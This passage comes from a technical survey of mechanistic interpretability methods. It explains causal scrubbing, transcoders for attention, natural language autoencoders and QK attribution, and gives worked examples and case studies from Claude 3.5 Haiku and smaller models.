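In most applications, the measure is the model's loss, but the method treats the "model" and the "metric" as one computation that ends in a number, and that number can come from an internal activation. The post gives the example of studying curve detectors, neurons in the Inception image classifier that respond to curves at particular angles. The quantity to explain is the correlation between a neuron's activation and whether the curve in the picture is close to the angle the neuron responds to. To test the hypothesis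 that an earlier layer passes on only the curve's angle, one can replace that layer's activations with those from another picture that has the same angle and a different background. If the hypothesis is right, the correlation should remain.

The post compares this to the software that computes gradients during training. The software builds one graph that ends in the loss and works backwards through all of it, treating the model's part the same as the rest.

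Causal scrubbing can also test a formula for a component's activation. Let f(x) be the real activation and φ(x) the value the explanation predicts. The method rewrites f(x) as φ(x) + (f(x) − φ(x)), then replaces only the second term, the error, with its value on a random other input. If the model still performs well, the explanation captured what the rest of the network needed. The post recommends this over setting the error to zero, because zero may be a value the later layers never normally receive.

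Passing such a test does not prove that an explanation is true. In one of the post's examples, a model is asked for the last digit of a binary code, which it cannot compute. A right answer earns 2 points in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, while a wrong answer loses 1 point in easy mode and 20 in hard mode. "I don't know" always scores 0. The best strategy is to guess in easy mode and decline in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points if both modes are equally common.

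Suppose someone falsely claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. Scrubbing replaces each hard input with another input that should have the same answer according to this claim. Half of the replacements are easy inputs on which the model happened to guess that answer, so the scrubbed model is right on half of the hard cases and its average rises to about 2.6 points. A gain this large would look suspicious by itself, but a smaller one could cancel out a loss caused by another mistake in the explanation.

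### Training a substitute for an attention layer

Another way to explain a component's output is to train a more readable model to reproduce it. Transcoders are such models for MLP blocks. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes several attempts to do the same for attention layers. They ask readers to treat the results like something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

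They began with an *attention replacement layer*, which has many more heads than the original layer. They gave it the same inputs and trained it to match the original's outputs, with a penalty that favoured simple heads, in the hope that each new head would do one recognisable job. For each head, the penalty multiplies the size of the QK matrix by the size of the OV matrix and raises the product to a power β between 1/2 and 1. (The size here is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.)

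β has to lie between 1/2 and 1 for the penalty to separate unrelated jobs without splitting single ones. Suppose a layer does two unrelated jobs, and each needs a QK part of size 1 and an OV part of size 1. Two heads have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One head that did both jobs would have two parts of size 2 and a penalty of 4^β, which is more than 2 whenever β is above 1/2, so using separate heads gives the lower penalty. Now suppose a single job reads from one kind of place but passes on two dimensions of information. One head has parts of size 1 and 2 and a penalty of 2^β, while splitting the job between two heads gives a penalty of 2, so keeping the job in one head gives the lower penalty whenever β is below 1.

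Jermyn and colleagues found some heads with recognisable functions, but the results were always somewhat messy. They suspect they never got the training to work well. The layer was hard to scale to large numbers of heads, and they had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible designs.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) got a similar idea to work in a very small, two-layer transformer. It combined a trained replacement for attention, called Lorsa, with transcoders for the MLP blocks, so that readable parts covered the whole model. This showed a clear circuit for *induction*, the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "Sally" after "Aunt" when "Aunt Sally" has appeared before. The model was too limited to reveal much else.

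Jermyn and colleagues had more success with *multitoken transcoders*, which avoid part of the problem by reusing the original layer's attention patterns. An encoder first computes feature activations at every position. Each feature has its own learned mixture of the original heads' patterns, which then moves its activations between positions. A decoder uses the features that arrive at each position to predict the layer's output there.

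To continue the earlier example, suppose a feature has activation 3 at "dogs" and 0 elsewhere. Its mixture gives a loading of 1 to the head from that example, which puts a weight of 0.665 on "dogs" at "sleep", and a loading of 0.5 to a second head, which puts a weight of 0.2 on "dogs". The feature arrives at "sleep" with a value of 3 × (0.665 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 2.3.

Multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features, trained on an 18-layer model, learned many features with clean attention patterns. One reads from surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that the text is about to negate, and its output changes sign once the negation appears. The induction features rely mainly on known induction heads.

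### Features spread across heads

A multitoken transcoder can also test whether a single attention head is a sensible unit to analyze separately. Jermyn and colleagues trained a version that restricted each feature to one head. At equal reconstruction error, it usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features as the unrestricted version. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens with no obvious relationship.

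Some loss was inevitable because the single-head version is a restricted form of the other. The size of the loss and the drop in quality are better evidence that the model spreads individual features over several heads, which the paper calls *attention superposition*. Jermyn and colleagues consider the result moderate evidence for this hypothesis.

The spreading seems to cross layers too. In a separate experiment, sparse autoencoders were trained on the value vectors of all the heads in layer 4, on those in layer 10, and on both sets together. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. If that is typical, an explanation of one head's output will often describe only part of a larger computation. A single head is still a well-defined component, but a group of heads, or a learned feature that draws on several, may be a better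 unit to explain.

They also asked whether researchers could study what a head moves separately from where the head moves it. They trained a transcoder whose features had to come from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so it only had to learn the movement. Except when they allowed very few active features and a large error, this transcoder did about as well as a normal single-head transcoder or substantially worse, and its features were harder to interpret. This suggests the QK and OV parts are coupled, and explaining the attention pattern alone will miss part of what the head does.

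A simpler option is to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of an attention layer. It is easier to train because each training example is a single position instead of a whole text, and its features are broadly interpretable. But the features show only where information arrives, not where it came from, and a feature can draw on different heads in different prompts. Jermyn and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs and found them moderately useful, but less than expected. Many resembled features that were already in the graph or could be guessed from it.

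Kamath and colleagues considered attention-output autoencoders and multitoken transcoders for their graphs but rejected both for now. Errors built up in the residual stream across layers until terms for unexplained error dominated the graphs. They instead trained autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, although this made contributions through the MLP blocks nonlinear again.

Neither multitoken transcoders nor attention-output autoencoders can explain why a head attends where it does, because the transcoders take their attention patterns from the original model and the autoencoders don't use attention patterns at all. Jermyn and colleagues call this the core remaining problem and have begun separate work on it.

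### Rebuilding an activation from a description

The substitutes above describe a component's output with numbers attached to features, whereas the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use ordinary text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector from the residual stream and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, produces a vector from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared distance between this vector and the original.

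The reconstructor is itself a cut network. It begins as a copy of the model under study that stops at the layer h came from, with a linear map added at the end.

The training objective doesn't require the text to make sense, and in early runs it sometimes degenerated into gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reconstructions typically explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations at that stage, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

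The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one description included a historical source that the passage never mentions. Broad claims about a text's theme were right more often than specific ones. Deleting true claims made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did, but only on average, so this gives little help in judging a single claim. The verbalizer is also a large language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

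Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions to test whether they capture something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet to finish whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a rhyme that fitted the edit, usually "mouse" or "house".

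They also tried replacing the activation entirely with the vector rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. A reconstruction with a low average error can therefore fail to have the expected effect on the rest of the model.

### When a close match misses what matters

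That failure illustrates the main objection to explaining a component by matching its output. Squared error weights errors in all directions equally, but later layers may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. Suppose a component outputs (10, 0.1) and later layers use only the second number. A substitute that outputs (10, 0) has a squared error of only 0.01, but it erases the one value that later layers use. A substitute that outputs (9, 0.1) has a squared error 100 times as large, but it doesn't affect later layers at all.

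Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that ordinary sparse autoencoders are trained for the wrong goal. With a large enough dictionary, an autoencoder can keep dividing features into more specific ones that slightly reduce the error but make no difference to the network. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues point to the opposite mistake of neglecting features with small activations but a strong influence on the output.

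The problem would remain even if researchers compared only substitutes with the same error. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features but preserve different information. In his two-dimensional example, the reconstructions are wrong by the same amount but in different coordinates, so the better choice depends on which coordinate is needed.

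Several experiments suggest that this matters in real models:

- Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with pruned sets of the model's own neurons, corrected by a learned linear map. The transcoders' reconstruction error fell within the range of the neuron-based versions, but they changed the model's predictions substantially more than any of them.
- *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examined six autoencoders at one place in Gemma-3 1B. Their reconstruction error had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how badly the features' effects explained the model's behaviour when combined.
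- *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested 48 crosscoders, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Reconstruction error had a correlation of only 0.08 with the change in how well one of the models used tools.

All 48 crosscoder reconstructions made the model better at using tools, possibly because they removed noise. A faithful copy would have left the model's performance unchanged, so improvement is a doubtful measure of fidelity here.

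Some evidence also suggests that the local error is informative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found a clean power law between squared error and the effect on the model's predictions when only the size of the autoencoder varied. The relationship did not always hold when the number of active features changed after training. Squared error thus seems to be a good guide to whether a larger autoencoder of the same kind is better, but a poor one for choosing between different kinds.

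The natural reply to the objection is to train the substitute on its downstream effects. Braun and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small and called it *end-to-end* training. They put the autoencoder's output back into the model, ran the remaining layers, and minimised the KL divergence between the new predictions and the original ones. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The table compares three autoencoders that worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts.

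| Training goal | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the final predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the predictions and later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary autoencoder needed more than twice as many active features as the end-to-end one. But with end-to-end training, a substitute can lead to the right prediction through a different computation from the original model's. For example, it might rely on an operation in a later layer that the model normally uses for another purpose. Braun and colleagues found signs of this, as activations at every later layer were much further from the original ones with the end-to-end autoencoder in place than with the ordinary one.

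For this reason, the third version adds the squared error at all later layers to the training goal. It kept most of the savings, and its activations in the later layers were about as close to the original ones as the ordinary autoencoder's were. Both kinds of downstream training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training the ordinary autoencoder.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of this extra computation is unnecessary. He trained autoencoders in the ordinary way and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few per cent of a typical training run. This removed 20–50% of the increase in the model's loss and usually worked as well as using end-to-end training throughout.

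His results also make the original objection look less serious. Several different corrections gave similar improvements, and combining them added little. Even a tiny, rank-2 change to the autoencoder gave more than half the benefit. Ordinary training apparently finds mostly useful features and makes one common error that is easy to fix. On tests of how useful the features are for interpretability, the extra training improved some scores and lowered others, so a smaller effect on the model's loss did not reliably mean better explanations.

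Deshpande's remedy had similarly mixed results. He trained autoencoders to preserve whatever a new linear model could read from the activations. In GPT-2 small, this reduced the distortion of such readings by 10.6–11.4% without increasing the squared error. But his autoencoders did worse than ordinary ones on indirect object identification, which depends on what GPT-2's existing layers can read.

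Measures of downstream effect can mislead too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies models whose activations vary far more along one direction than along any other. An autoencoder can score well by reconstructing that direction, even if it reconstructs the rest badly. When researchers instead rank features by how much removing them affects the model, the top features often reconstruct the same direction and change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. Letting the dominant direction bypass the autoencoder improved the reconstruction of everything else and made the top features more consistent.

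The kind of fidelity an explanation needs depends on its purpose. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* made a similar point about grouping neurons. The groups should reproduce the activations if the goal is to show what a network detected, the gradients if it is to show what would change the network's behaviour, and the attributions if it is to show what caused its present behaviour.

Downstream training favours whatever affects the model's predictions on the training text. Braun and colleagues give an example of a direction that their ordinary autoencoder represented faithfully but their third version did not, because it had little effect on the predictions. Dropping that direction improves an account of how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text, but it leaves a gap in an account of everything the component computes, including information that might matter only on unusual inputs.

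## Why a head attends where it does

Multitoken transcoders copy attention patterns from the original model and attribution graphs freeze them, so neither can explain why a head reads from one position rather than another. To find out, researchers can make the attention score the output of the smaller network. The score is a convenient target because, apart from layer normalization, it is computed from the residual stream using only multiplication and addition.

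### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Let x_q be the residual stream at the position that reads and x_k the residual stream at the position it might read from. The query is W_Q x_q, the key is W_K x_k, and the score is their dot product divided by √d. Combining the constants into one matrix, M = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d, gives

s = x_qᵀ M x_k.

This function is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. If x_q is the sum of two vectors, the score is the sum of the scores each would produce alone, and the same is true for x_k.

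The *QK attribution* of Kamath and colleagues relies on this property. A sparse autoencoder expresses each vector as a sum of features with activations a and directions d, a bias vector b that is the same for every text, and an error e:

x_q = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + b + e and x_k = Σⱼ a′ⱼ dⱼ + b + e′.

Substituting these into the formula and multiplying out gives

s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ a′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ) + terms with a bias + terms with an error.

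Each term in the double sum pairs a query feature, active at the reading position, with a key feature, active at the other position. The activations depend on the text, but the pair's weight, dᵢᵀ M dⱼ, depends only on the parameters of the head and the autoencoder, so one can compute it before running the model on any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore treats the table of weights as a description of a head's potential interactions.

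Suppose two query features have activations 2 and 1, two key features have activations 3 and 1, and the bias and error terms are zero. The four pair weights are 0.5, 0, 0.1 and −0.4.

| | Key feature 1 (activation 3) | Key feature 2 (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Query feature 2 (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4 |

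The score is 2.9, mainly because query feature 1 and key feature 1 contribute 3.0 as a pair. Query feature 1 contributes 3.0 in total and key feature 1 contributes 3.3, but both totals include the 3.0 from the pair. Separate lists of the top query and key features can therefore hide which ones interact. Neuronpedia, a public interpretability site, now shows both the top single features and the top pairs for attention features in Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

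The term that pairs the query-side bias with a key feature raises the score of any position where that feature is active, whatever the reading position contains. The term that pairs a query feature with the key-side bias raises every score by the same amount, so it has no effect after the softmax. The error terms can't be interpreted, so the larger they are, the less complete the explanation is.

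Real models add two complications, layer normalization and rotary position embeddings. Kamath and colleagues replace layer normalization with a linear approximation. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use, rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so M changes with the distance between the two tokens. Kamath and colleagues describe their method only for attention without this rotation, though they expect the basic idea to carry over. Franco and colleagues first apply a suitable rotation to the residual-stream vectors. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a single matrix per head then gives the correct score at every distance.

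### What the sum leaves out

QK attribution explains one score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of other positions. If there is one other position, with a score of 1.9, the weight on the original key is e^2.9 / (e^2.9 + e^1.9) ≈ 0.73. If the other position's score were 3.9, the weight would be only 0.27, although the table above would be the same.

Comparing a key with its rival can also change which features seem important, because both scores use the same query, and a query feature that raises one may raise the other too. Suppose the rival position has the same two key features, with activations of 2 and 0.75. Its four contributions are then 2.0, 0, 0.2 and −0.3, which add up to 1.9. The original key's score is 1.0 higher, and its contributions differ from the rival's by 1.0, 0, 0.1 and −0.1.

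The pair that contributed 3.0 to the score contributes only 1.0 to the lead. If we remove query feature 1, both scores fall to −0.1 and the head divides its attention equally. Someone with only the first table would expect the original score to fall to −0.1 while the rival stayed at 1.9, which would give a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5.

One can at least set aside the parts of a score that make no difference between positions. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) does this for a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It first computes the average activation at each position in a text, over the whole dataset. It then trains a crosscoder (here, an autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features) on how far each activation departs from that average. Every query and key now has an average part and a part specific to the input, and multiplying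 out gives four terms:

- Average query with average key shows the head's default behaviour, such as reading evenly from the whole text or mostly from the last few tokens.
- Average query with specific key picks out tokens that attract attention from everywhere.
- Specific query with average key shows which tokens raise their own scores across the board. In practice this effect is usually about the same at every position, so the softmax removes most of it.
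- Specific query with specific key picks out particular pairs of tokens, and one can split it further into pairs of features as before.

This resembles the split into features and bias, except that the constant part is an average that researchers measured, so it describes what the head does by default. The paper also plots the weights between the features active at two positions in one text, and one pair is far stronger than all the others. If that were typical, a short list of pairs could replace most of the sum. So far, the evidence for attention is a few examples from a very small model.

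### Choosing which heads to explain

A score is only worth explaining if the head affects the behaviour in question, and a graph with frozen attention doesn't show which heads carried an edge. Kamath and colleagues add this information as *head loadings*. If a source feature with activation aₛ and direction vₛ influences a target feature with activation aₜ and direction vₜ, the loading of head h is

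aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ O_h V_h vₛ) × A_h,

where O_h V_h is the head's OV part and A_h is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Suppose the activations are 2 and 1. A head with an OV term of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9 has a loading of 0.9, while a head with an OV term of 1.5 and a weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.3. The first head carries three quarters of what these two move, so its score is the one to explain.

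The formula only works between adjacent layers. Over longer distances, information can pass through a chain of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of the 12 heads in each layer or skip the layer, so there are 13⁵, or about 371,000, paths across five layers. This is why Kamath and colleagues put autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one attention layer, although several heads in that layer may still contribute to the same edge.

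Because a loading is proportional to the attention weight, this procedure favours heads with high attention weights. A head that would have copied the wrong answer, but gave it almost no attention, has a loading near zero even if that low attention was crucial.

### What QK attribution found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied head loadings and QK attribution to several prompts that their earlier graphs had failed to explain. One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The earlier graph showed only that Haiku predicted "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally" in the prompt.

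The new analysis found two steps. Early in the computation, a group of heads moves information from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", where it becomes a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Their scores come mostly from pairing first-name features on the query side with features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. Later, at the second "Aunt", other heads give high scores to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

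To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with the highest loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from "Sally" only where these heads computed their scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The edit left the rest of the model's information about "Sally" in place, so the change in its predictions is good evidence that the feature helps direct attention.

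Getting this effect took many heads, probably because later heads start attending when earlier ones stop. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They also left out positional information, which presumably matters when a text mentions several aunts.

A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that one attention score can have several independent causes. At the second "Mary", query features for "Mary" interact with key features for the token after "Mary", and aunt-or-uncle query features interact with aunt-or-uncle key features. Pairs that mix the two groups contribute little. The resulting table of contributions has a rank of at least 2, so no single pair of query and key directions could reproduce it.

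A head can also match different words, for example because they rhyme. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Haiku that attends from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". The top query-side feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the top key-side feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV part copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, so only the QK part needs information about rhyme.

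For another prompt, a French request for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku outputs "grand" (big). The heads that turn "small" into "large" have attention scores that depend partly on features for opposites on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the opposite features, Haiku began to predict "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

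*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examined a similar prompt in a model trained further to make its attention sparse. Five attention components in late layers, all moving information between the same two positions in parallel, carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small". The paper describes its results as consistent with those from Haiku, but the agreement is loose, because the features for "opposite" mainly affected the keys in the sparse model and the queries in Haiku.

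#### The multiple-choice question

In the question about the year World War II ended, the heads that copy the letter "B" into the answer attend to option B because it has a "correct answer" feature. Luger and colleagues interpret the matching feature on the query side as meaning that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias also interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when a question requires one.

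To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" feature on the tokens for option B. In other runs, they also added it to the tokens for option A or C. They think the resulting changes in Haiku's answer confirm the mechanism.

Here, QK attribution explains how the model found the option marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that the mark comes from features for 1945 as the end of the war and features for the end of the war in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the process further because error terms, the parts of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, dominated the inputs from other tokens.

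#### Bananas and arithmetic

In the most surprising case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls that bananas are yellow and then compares that with the colour in the question.

A feature for plausible properties leads to "Yes" when the colour is yellow, and a feature for discordant statements leads to "No" when it is red. Both get strong input from features on "banana", but those input features don't differ in any way that explains the two answers. The answers differ because different heads carry the information. "Concordance heads" attend from "yellow" to "banana", "discordance heads" attend from "red" to "banana", and each kind converts much the same information about bananas into a different answer. Banana–yellow pairs raise the attention scores of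 concordance heads and lower those of discordance heads, while banana–red pairs do the reverse.

The comparison between the fruit and the colour therefore happens in the QK part, and a graph with frozen attention would omit it entirely.

Kamath and colleagues tested the account by adding a "red" feature and subtracting a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took larger edits than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. One possible reason is that a statement has to pass several checks to be accepted, but one mismatch is enough to reject it.

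The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Query-side features represent numbers separated by intervals of five and interact with "5" or "6" on the key side. Again, the model seems to check whether the numbers have a property that the right ones would have, rather than computing the sum first.

The eigenvalues of the QK matrix also provide evidence, and they don't depend on the autoencoder. They tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads, which fits the idea that concordance heads respond to a match and discordance heads to a mismatch. But Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary, and they don't know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

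In all these cases, the researchers chose the prompts and looked for interpretable pairs by hand. The interventions show that these pairs matter, but not how often the method would succeed on an arbitrary prompt or how much of each score the interpretable pairs account for.

### Methods that need less, or something else

QK attribution requires a trained autoencoder at every layer, and the autoencoders' errors limit what it can explain. Other methods have different starting points and often explain something slightly different.

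| Method | What it needs | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Trained features at each layer | One attention score |
| ACC++ | The model's weights and one run on the prompt | One attention weight |
| QK diagonalization | New query and key features trained for the head | A head's attention patterns |
| Contrastive covariances | A feature chosen in advance and prompts that vary it | The part of the scores due to that feature |
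| Rule extraction | Trained features before and after the head | When a feature of the head's output is active |

#### Directions from the weights

ACC++, the method of Franco and colleagues that removes contributions until a head stops attending, finds its directions by singular value decomposition. This standard procedure writes the QK matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with a strength σ, one direction u on the query side and one direction v on the key side. The score is then

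s = Σₖ (x_q · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_k).

Each query direction interacts with only one key direction, so there are at most as many terms as the head has dimensions. However, the directions come from the weights alone and may not mean anything to a person.

Many of them apparently do. Franco and colleagues ran three models on 100 prompts and collected 13,000 to 23,000 *signals* from each model. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. A language model described each signal from the texts where it was strongest, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. The difference was statistically significant for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

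That is a low standard, meant only to separate signals from noise, according to Franco and colleagues. The result was also worst for Gemma, by far the largest of the three models. The judge's median accuracy was 0.60 for Gemma and 0.70 for GPT-2, compared with 0.76 in earlier work on autoencoder features.

The signals still show differences that a list of heads would not. When the models had to identify the indirect object in several languages, the same heads often took part but received different signals depending on the language. In GPT-2 small, the signals also depended on the order of the two names. One head can therefore attend to the correct name for different reasons on different prompts.

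#### Learned pairs

Jermyn and colleagues also want each query feature to interact with only one key feature, but they learn the features from data. In *QK diagonalization*, one encoder turns a head's query into features and another does the same for its key. The score is the sum of each query feature multiplied by the key feature in the same position, so a table of interactions would be filled only on the diagonal. Training compares the softmax of these scores with the head's real attention pattern and penalises having too many features active at once.

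This target includes the competition between positions, which QK attribution leaves out, but the results were mixed. With one number per feature on each side, the researchers struggled to get the normalized squared error down to about 0.25 without nearly as many active features as the head has dimensions. Regardless of the total number of features, about 1,000 induction features made almost all of the contribution, and the rest were inactive or cancelled one another out.

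The useful features were often easy to understand and matched much more than repeated words. Some matched surnames, others syllables that start with C or K, and others words for directions. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that one number per side is too little to represent what a head compares, so they have moved on to features with several dimensions.

Other evidence supports that suspicion. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* found that its trained replacement for attention got significantly worse with fewer QK dimensions, especially with fewer than the original heads had. An earlier method, from Wynrow and Sharkey's 2024 paper *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, learned query and key features without restricting them to matching pairs. It then learned a mask that removed most of the pairs, on the assumption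 that most query features contribute only noise to the scores of most key features.

#### Contrasting matches and mismatches

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training altogether, but one has to say in advance which feature to look for. Suppose the question is whether a head compares categories, such as fruit and animals. For each query, one collects keys that match its category and keys that do not, while keeping everything else the same on average. One then averages the matrix qkᵀ, which contains the product of every query coordinate with every key coordinate, over the matching pairs and over the mismatched pairs, and subtracts:

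ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | mismatch].

For example, suppose queries and keys each have two coordinates. The first is +1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is unrelated to category. The product of the first coordinates is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for mismatched ones, a difference of 2. The other products have the same average in both groups, so their differences are 0. ΔC has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, which correctly identifies the one dimension the comparison uses. In a real head, singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the number of dimensions and their directions in the queries and keys.

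The method worked on small heads that Lee and colleagues had trained to compare two known variables, as long as each head had enough dimensions for both. When a head had too few, it compressed the variables into shared dimensions and the method miscounted them. Even with enough dimensions, the heads split each variable into independent parts. The method found features as the researchers defined them, which were not necessarily the units the head used.

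Lee and colleagues then studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. Some of the heads they examined attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, one dimension was enough to represent each of five categories. Swapping these five dimensions between the keys of two items, such as a fruit and an animal, moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping five random dimensions did. Some of the attention did not move, so the heads must also use something else.

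A second test described objects in boxes, such as jam in box Z, and then asked which box held the jam. Heads can find the box by the object's place in the list or by the object's identity. Order information usually took 2 or 3 dimensions, while identity took 9 or 10, which is another reason to doubt that one number per side is enough. Swapping both kinds of information moved most of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping either alone moved less.

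Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also divide each score into a part from order, a part from identity and an unexplained remainder. This is more informative than a list of interpretable pairs because it shows how much of the score is unexplained. In one example, the order part favoured a wrong box, a mistake that could easily be missed in the final attention pattern. If the order and identity dimensions overlap, though, the shared part is attributed to whichever set the researchers subtract first.

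### From single scores to rules

Explaining many individual attention scores does not necessarily yield a general rule for where a head attends. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku that, among other things, joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, although QK attributions on individual examples suggested that it would do so for every year from 1000 to 1999.

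Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to obtain the rules directly in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and asked when each feature is active. The simplest rules are *skip-gram* rules. For example, one feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier. This rule requires a positive weight between the query feature for "then" and the key feature for "If", so that the head attends to "If", and a positive OV weight from "If" to the output feature, so that attending to "If" activates the feature.

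A dictionary of features has far too many possible pairs to check, so Friedman and colleagues selected up to 100 key features and 100 query features for each output feature. They ranked these pairs, up to 10,000 in all, by their weights or by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most output features well, though the rules worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to distinguish the texts with a feature's highest activations from random texts where it was inactive. The test left out weak activations, which are probably harder to predict.

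A feature can also depend on what is absent. One feature is active at "com" when "://" appeared earlier, as in a web address. But if "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Explaining a single score leaves out this competition between positions. In the worked example, adding a third position with a score of 3.9 would reduce the weight on the original key from 0.73 to 0.24 without changing its score. If the head passes on nothing useful from that third position, the output feature may switch off.

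Someone who looks only at texts that activate a feature would probably miss such a rule. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect by inserting the distracting token up to four times at the start of a text, and the feature's average activation fell as they added more copies. It is less clear how common absence rules are. The paper reports them for over a quarter of first-layer features in its abstract, over a third of skip-gram features in its introduction, and the majority in its results section. Only 5–25% of texts that fit a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor.

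Some features depend on how many times a word appears. One in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times, so no single pair of positions can explain its value.

The procedure assumes that the key feature that attracts attention is also the one whose information the head passes on, but this need not be true. A head that detects whether the previous word was an adjective might attend by position alone, then pass on information about the kind of word at that position. Friedman and colleagues also treat each pair of features as sufficient by itself. In a real attention score, a negative contribution from the distance between "If" and "then" could outweigh a positive one from the words themselves, and a rule based only on the two words would then make the wrong prediction.

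## Whether one description of a component holds on all inputs

Researchers found most of the heads described so far by using a few chosen prompts. Kamath and colleagues, for example, used multiple-choice questions to find heads that attend to the correct option and copy its letter. That description may be accurate for multiple-choice questions but poor for the head as a whole, because such questions are a tiny part of a language model's input. Researchers therefore have to state which inputs an explanation covers, and they need evidence from more than one task to claim that it covers all of them.

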